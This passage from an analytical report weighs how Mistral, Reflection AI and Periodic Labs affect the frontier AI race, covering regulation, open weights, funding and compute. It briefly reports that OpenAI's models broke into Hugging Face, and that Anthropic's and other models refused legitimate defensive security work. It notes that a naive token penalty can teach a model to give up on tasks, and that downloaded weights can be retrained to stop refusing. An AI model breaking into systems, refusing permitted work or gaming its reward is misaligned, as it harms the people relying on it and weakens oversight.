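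Cédric O, an advisory co-founder who had been a digital minister under President Macron, did much of Mistral's public affairs work. Critics objected that he had supported stricter technology regulation in government and then lobbied against tougher provisions in the EU AI Act.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

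The rules for smaller models are therefore weaker than Parliament wanted, and the exemption suited Mistral. But the campaign failed to keep binding rules on models out of the law. It is also hard to separate Mistral's influence from that of the German lab Aleph Alpha and the large American companies, which also lobbied. The compromise gave the leading labs little room to speed up, because their largest models exceed the threshold and are subject to the full set of duties.

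Criticism grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some EU lawmakers felt they had made concessions to a European champion that was now working with an American giant. However, Nolan reports that France's transparency authority found no problem with O's move to the private sector, and that Mensch maintains the Act's compliance thresholds burden smaller companies and nonprofits most.

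That argument fits Mistral less well now. If the estimate for Large 4 is right, training the model used about twice the Act's compute threshold. Meeting its 2026 revenue target would also put Mistral above the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's proposed test for which developers a frontier law should cover.

### The dispute over open releases

Mistral had told investors that it would release models in stages and let a "red team" of testers look for harmful behaviour first. It then released Mistral 7B by posting a download link on social media. Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests language models for safety, spent 20 minutes with the chat version and was shocked by how readily it followed malicious instructions. Mistral described that version as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism and invited outside developers to help add guardrails.

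A more basic objection to all open-weight models is that a developer can't recall weights people have already downloaded, and that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Defenders of open models answered that Mistral 7B was too weak to help a criminal much more than a search engine could. In its memo, Mistral argued that secret models are themselves a safety problem because customers can't inspect them. Mensch's broader concern is power, because he expects resentment and instability if a handful of American companies collect all the benefits of AI.

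The defence that Mistral's models are weak no longer applies to Large 4. Mistral advertises a score of 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability. Several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral argues that defenders need to do this kind of work, and an incident in July 2026 supports that argument. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff asked Anthropic's models for help. The models repeatedly refused, so the staff switched to a Chinese open model.

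Mistral was more careful this time, holding back the weights for about three weeks while security companies and state authorities tested the model. Mistral reports that the finished version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure applies to the model before anyone has retrained it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Stock meant this to reassure customers, but the critics object to releasing weights for the same reason.

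Mistral took less care with its 2023 releases than it had promised, but those releases are not evidence that another developer cut its testing in response.

### A European contest

In May 2026 Mensch warned the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state" dependent on American technology. A month later, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. Jordan Bardella, the leader of France's National Rally, called on the state to fast-track support for Mistral.

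Mistral had already attracted strategic investors. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung. One of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance among the investors.

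Part of the money is for computing power. Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres in France and Sweden and plans to have 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, according to VentureBeat (2026). It trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster. The planned 2027 capacity would be 20 times as large, although customers will use some of it.

Mistral did encourage governments to see AI as a national contest. Its 2023 memo already called Europe's lack of a serious contender "a major geopolitical issue". But the American order probably did more to persuade governments than three years of Mistral's warnings. Restricting the leading models made other countries keener to pay for their own. A pause that left Europe without access to American models could do the same, which may be a difficulty for any plan to slow AI down.

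So far this European effort is a small part of the race. Mistral is aiming for €1 billion of revenue in 2026, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $47 billion by August. Mistral still depends on Nvidia's chips. In August it also began offering a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its platform, according to its announcement *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

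### Have the leading labs reacted?

Competitors took more notice of Mistral than of Inflection, judging by their answers to the CMA. Still, no leading lab is on record as bringing forward a release, raising its budget or shortening its safety tests because of Mistral.

Companies rarely publish their reasons for such decisions, so other developers may have reacted to Mistral without saying so. They are most likely to have done so in early 2024, when Mistral Large came close to GPT-4. But Google and Anthropic reached that level at about the same time, and OpenAI had more to fear from them because they had far more money. Mixtral's design was not new to OpenAI either, since Patel and Nishball describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model too.

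## Do Reflection AI and Periodic Labs compete at the frontier?

Much like Mistral in 2023, Reflection AI wants to give away models as strong as the best closed ones, but it has far more money and presents itself as the American company to do it. Periodic Labs is looking for new materials, so it affects the race mainly through the researchers it hired away and the tools it might produce.

### From coding agents to an open frontier lab

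Reflection AI's founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, left Google DeepMind in early 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They spent their first year building coding agents in secret. Their agent Asimov ran on other companies' models, according to FutureSearch, which forecasts the progress of AI labs.

Reflection had raised $130 million by March 2025, at a valuation of about $545 million. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion and began to present itself as America's open frontier lab. FutureSearch lists a little-noticed round of roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion. By that figure, Reflection's valuation had grown about 46-fold in a year, though it had not yet released a model of its own.

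Reflection AI spends much of its money on rented chips. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that the company signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX in June for Nvidia's GB300 chips and a $1 billion deal with the cloud provider Nebius in July. The SpaceX rent is about $150 million a month, so $6.3 billion would cover three and a half years. But either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so only about $450 million is committed at any time.

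Sales are unlikely to cover that rent soon. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, with a range of $5 million to $380 million a year. Reflection therefore has to keep persuading investors that it is catching up.

### What Beam took to train

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral, with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). At six floating-point operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a third of its estimate for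 DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The pretraining run used 6,144 GB300 chips for just under four weeks. At full speed, those chips could have performed about eleven times as many operations as the six-operations rule gives for the run. Part of the gap arises because chips lose time when a mixture-of-experts model passes data between them, and because the rule leaves out some of the work. Still, the gap suggests that estimates based on chip counts can be too high. This may be true of the Mistral Large 4 estimate, which assumed that the chips ran at 40% of full speed.

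Reflection then used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. That is 1.7 times as many chips as in pretraining, for about as long. If each chip did as much useful arithmetic as in pretraining, this stage added 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brought the total to about 8.9 × 10²⁴. The true figure could be well above or below that, because chips work very differently during reinforcement learning.

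By this estimate, Beam falls just short of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that both the EU AI Act and Anthropic's June proposal use. Reflection's rent to SpaceX alone comes to $1.8 billion a year, so the company would probably already meet Anthropic's spending condition. A slightly larger successor to Beam would bring Reflection under both sets of rules.

During reinforcement learning, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and Reflection penalised it for using unnecessary tokens. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou said that if developers apply the penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. His remedy was a very large amount of practice, which he said teaches a model to solve the task and stay brief.

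### How far Beam trails the leaders

Reflection makes modest claims for Beam. It says Beam is competitive on coding and agent tasks with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai released in July and replaced in August. Reflection reports that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.3 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software, it reports 80.9 for Beam and 77.6 for Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines.

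Reflection makes a larger claim about efficiency, estimating that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computation, though it calls the comparison approximate. Marshall notes that DeepSeek is missing from Reflection's chart of scores against tokens, an awkward omission given DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. Artificial Analysis offered some independent support, saying that Beam appeared unusually token-efficient for its level of ability, based on early indicators.

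In independent evaluations, Beam scores much closer to GLM-5.2 than to the frontier. Artificial Analysis changed its index eleven days after Beam's weights came out, so scores are comparable only within a row of this table.

| Intelligence Index version | Beam | Best open-weight model | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3.2 | 30 | 46 (Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 58 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 46.5 (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5, at launch of version 5) |

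The older scores for the leading models and the version 5 scores for Beam and Kimi K3.1 Pro come from FutureSearch. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the score for Opus 5.5. It also lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, at 36, about twice Beam's score. Mistral's finished Large 4 also scores higher than Beam, at 26.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab as far behind as Reflection changes nothing, because the leaders have many closer rivals. So any pressure Reflection adds must come from what it gives away, its effect on governments, or the models it might train next. FutureSearch notes that Reflection presented Beam as a quick preview trained on fairly modest compute, so Reflection's chips and staff could probably produce a stronger model.

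### Safety testing and the reported exemption

Reflection AI announced Beam while its final red-teaming was still under way, and released the weights eleven days later. The company had a job advertisement for a safety researcher who would test for misuse and alignment failures and act as a "critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". The plan was sensible, but the advertisement doesn't show how strictly Reflection vetted its releases in practice.

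The testing matters because training can produce behaviour the developer didn't plan. When Reflection gave Beam access to the web during training, Beam learned without instruction to put questions to other AI models. This is useful for a coding agent, but a developer would want to find such behaviour before anyone can download the model.

Reflection, like Mistral, argues that open systems are safer because outsiders can inspect them. Inspection helps researchers find and fix flaws, but the fixes don't reach copies that criminals have already downloaded.

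According to FutureSearch, the White House finalised an exemption in August 2026 that frees American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews. FutureSearch does not give the terms, which determine how risky the exemption is. An exemption limited to weak models would pose little risk, but one with no capability limit would let powerful models skip review even though their weights cannot be recalled after release. The exemption could also intensify the race in a way that Beam's scores do not, because closed labs waiting for their own reviews could demand the same treatment. There is no evidence that lobbying by Reflection led to the exemption, although FutureSearch did see it as removing an obstacle to Beam's release.

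### An American answer to Chinese open models

Chinese companies lead in open models, and the argument Reflection's supporters make starts from that lead. Forlini reports that in early October the most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Tencent and Nvidia. The two highest-ranked American models were Nvidia's Nemotron, in sixth place, and OpenAI's open model, in nineteenth.

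Some businesses and governments want a model they can run on their own machines but will not use a Chinese one. Reflection has agreements with the US Department of Energy and the Pentagon, and plans for a 250-megawatt data centre in South Korea. Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026) argues that Reflection's model Beam matters because it gives the United States its own open-model system again, rather than because of its benchmark results. On this view, Reflection mostly replaces another supplier, which needn't make anyone train a stronger model.

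The objection is that Reflection opens another contest, in which governments compete over whose country releases the best open model. Reflection AI aims for more than a convenient substitute for GLM. It calls building superintelligence and making it accessible to everyone "the defining project of our time", and wants to keep that power from being "captured by a few". If it succeeded, a pause among the closed labs would be much harder to maintain, since any group with enough chips could continue from the published weights. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection also released its recipes for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Competitors in every country, including the Chinese labs, can study those recipes.

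So far, though, the contest has depended little on Reflection. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, the day before Beam's weights came out. Meta may have chosen the date with Beam in mind, but it could not have trained a model of that size in the ten days after Reflection's announcement. Chinese labs were already updating their open models every few months, and DeepSeek recently raised about $16 billion. Reflection itself shifted to open models after DeepSeek's success, so it seems more a product of this contest than its cause.

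### Nvidia's talks

Nvidia sells the chips that Reflection uses, has invested about $800 million in the company, and competes with it through its Nemotron models. On 10 October the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that one possibility was a hire-and-license deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, which could avoid a lengthy merger review.

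The talks were apparently still under way in late November. FutureSearch describes them as advanced, but *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still called them early-stage on 30 November.

As with Inflection, a purchase would remove an independent developer but free its team from further fundraising. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want strong open models to be widely available, because people who download them need hardware to run them.

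### Periodic Labs and its robotic laboratories

Liam Fedus, who led post-training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on materials at Google DeepMind, launched Periodic Labs in September 2025 with $300 million. That is about what Reflection pays SpaceX in rent over two months. Fedus, who had studied physics, argued that the main purpose of AI should be to accelerate science, not to automate office work. Neither founder said he started the company to beat his former employer to more general AI.

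Periodic believes the best models have nearly used up the text on the internet, so it plans to generate new data through experiments. A model proposes a material and a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and instruments measure what comes out. The measurements serve as training data and as the reward for reinforcement learning. Failed experiments are useful too, because scientists seldom publish them. One of the company's goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than today's.

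An earlier project shows the promise of this method and its weak point. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues, including Cubuk, reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought the automated analysis had often misread the data. If Periodic rewarded a model for similarly misread measurements, the model would learn the wrong chemistry.

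Periodic has recruited researchers for reinforcement learning and for mid-training, which is further training of a model that already has general abilities. This suggests that it adapts existing models and does not need to pretrain a frontier model of its own. If so, Periodic is more a user of frontier labs' models than a competitor to those labs. It would benefit if Mistral, Reflection or a Chinese lab released a better open model, and its success would not hurt them.

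Periodic's work could still feed back into AI progress. At launch it was already helping a semiconductor manufacturer with chips that overheat, and better materials could eventually make computing cheaper for every lab. But a new material usually takes years to get from a laboratory into a chip factory. Physical experiments are also slow: the Berkeley laboratory worked through between three and four targets a day, while Beam made more than three million attempts a day at tasks on computers. Materials research would therefore feed back into AI progress much more slowly than AI that writes code or designs AI experiments.

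The founders' departures had a more immediate effect on the labs they left. OpenAI lost Fedus, who led its post-training work, and at Periodic he works on a problem that does not bring the next general model any closer. Of all the departures among the five labs, his is perhaps the most likely to have slowed a leading lab slightly.

### Are neolabs a bet against superintelligence?

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* argues that neolabs as a group are too far behind to matter. It says Google, Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI despite huge resources. Anthropic and OpenAI also intend to automate AI research, so their lead should grow if AI starts to speed up the development of its successors. A startup that needs many years to catch up is worth backing only if this speedup never happens, so FutureSearch concludes that investors in neolabs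 must expect language models to plateau.

The forecast covers six labs, chosen because they pursue general AI with billions of dollars in backing, and Periodic is not one of them. Its median date for a frontier model from Reflection is October 2031, between Safe Superintelligence in April 2031 and Thinking Machines in January 2032. Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new company, follows in 2038. Reflection is projected to have 0.12 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2028, about an eightieth of the ten gigawatts that OpenAI is working toward. That would run about 46,000 chips at the same power per chip as the cluster Mistral used for Large 4, more than four times as many chips as Beam's reinforcement learning used.

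The forecast intervals are very wide. Reflection's date for reaching the frontier ranges from June 2028 to never, and its computing power from 0.01 to 0.6 gigawatts. FutureSearch researches a lab's current position, then adjusts its estimate for obstacles such as the leaders' scale or a possible acquisition. The forecasts rest more on judgement than on any measured trend. The Korean data centre alone would have twice the median forecast for Reflection's capacity if Reflection built it and could use it, but FutureSearch discounts the plan because the two sides have not agreed on a price.

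In August, FutureSearch gave a median forecast of 25 January 2027 for the release of Reflection's flagship model, with an 80% interval starting on 15 October 2026. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October, one day after the start of that interval and earlier than FutureSearch expected. But whether Beam was the flagship is debatable, since Reflection reportedly planned a larger version for early 2027.

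Under FutureSearch's demanding standard, a lab that releases models has a frontier model only if one ranks in the top five on a recognised index. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held all five of those places and Google's best listed model was sixth, so even Google did not meet the standard that day. A neolab could put real pressure on Google years before meeting that standard.

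The claim about investors is weaker than the forecasts. An investor who expects superintelligence in 2031 can still make money on Reflection if Nvidia buys it in 2027, and FutureSearch treats an acquisition as a serious possibility. FutureSearch's dates are also less conclusive than its title. It mentions an earlier forecast of superhuman AI around 2031, the same year as its median forecast for Reflection, and gives Reflection a one-in-ten chance of a frontier model by June 2028.

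Even if FutureSearch is right about who will win, a losing lab can still affect the others. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will hire 14 senior people from the three biggest labs by August 2027, the most of any lab on its list. Those departures could slow the three labs or push them to spend more, whether or not Reflection reaches the frontier.
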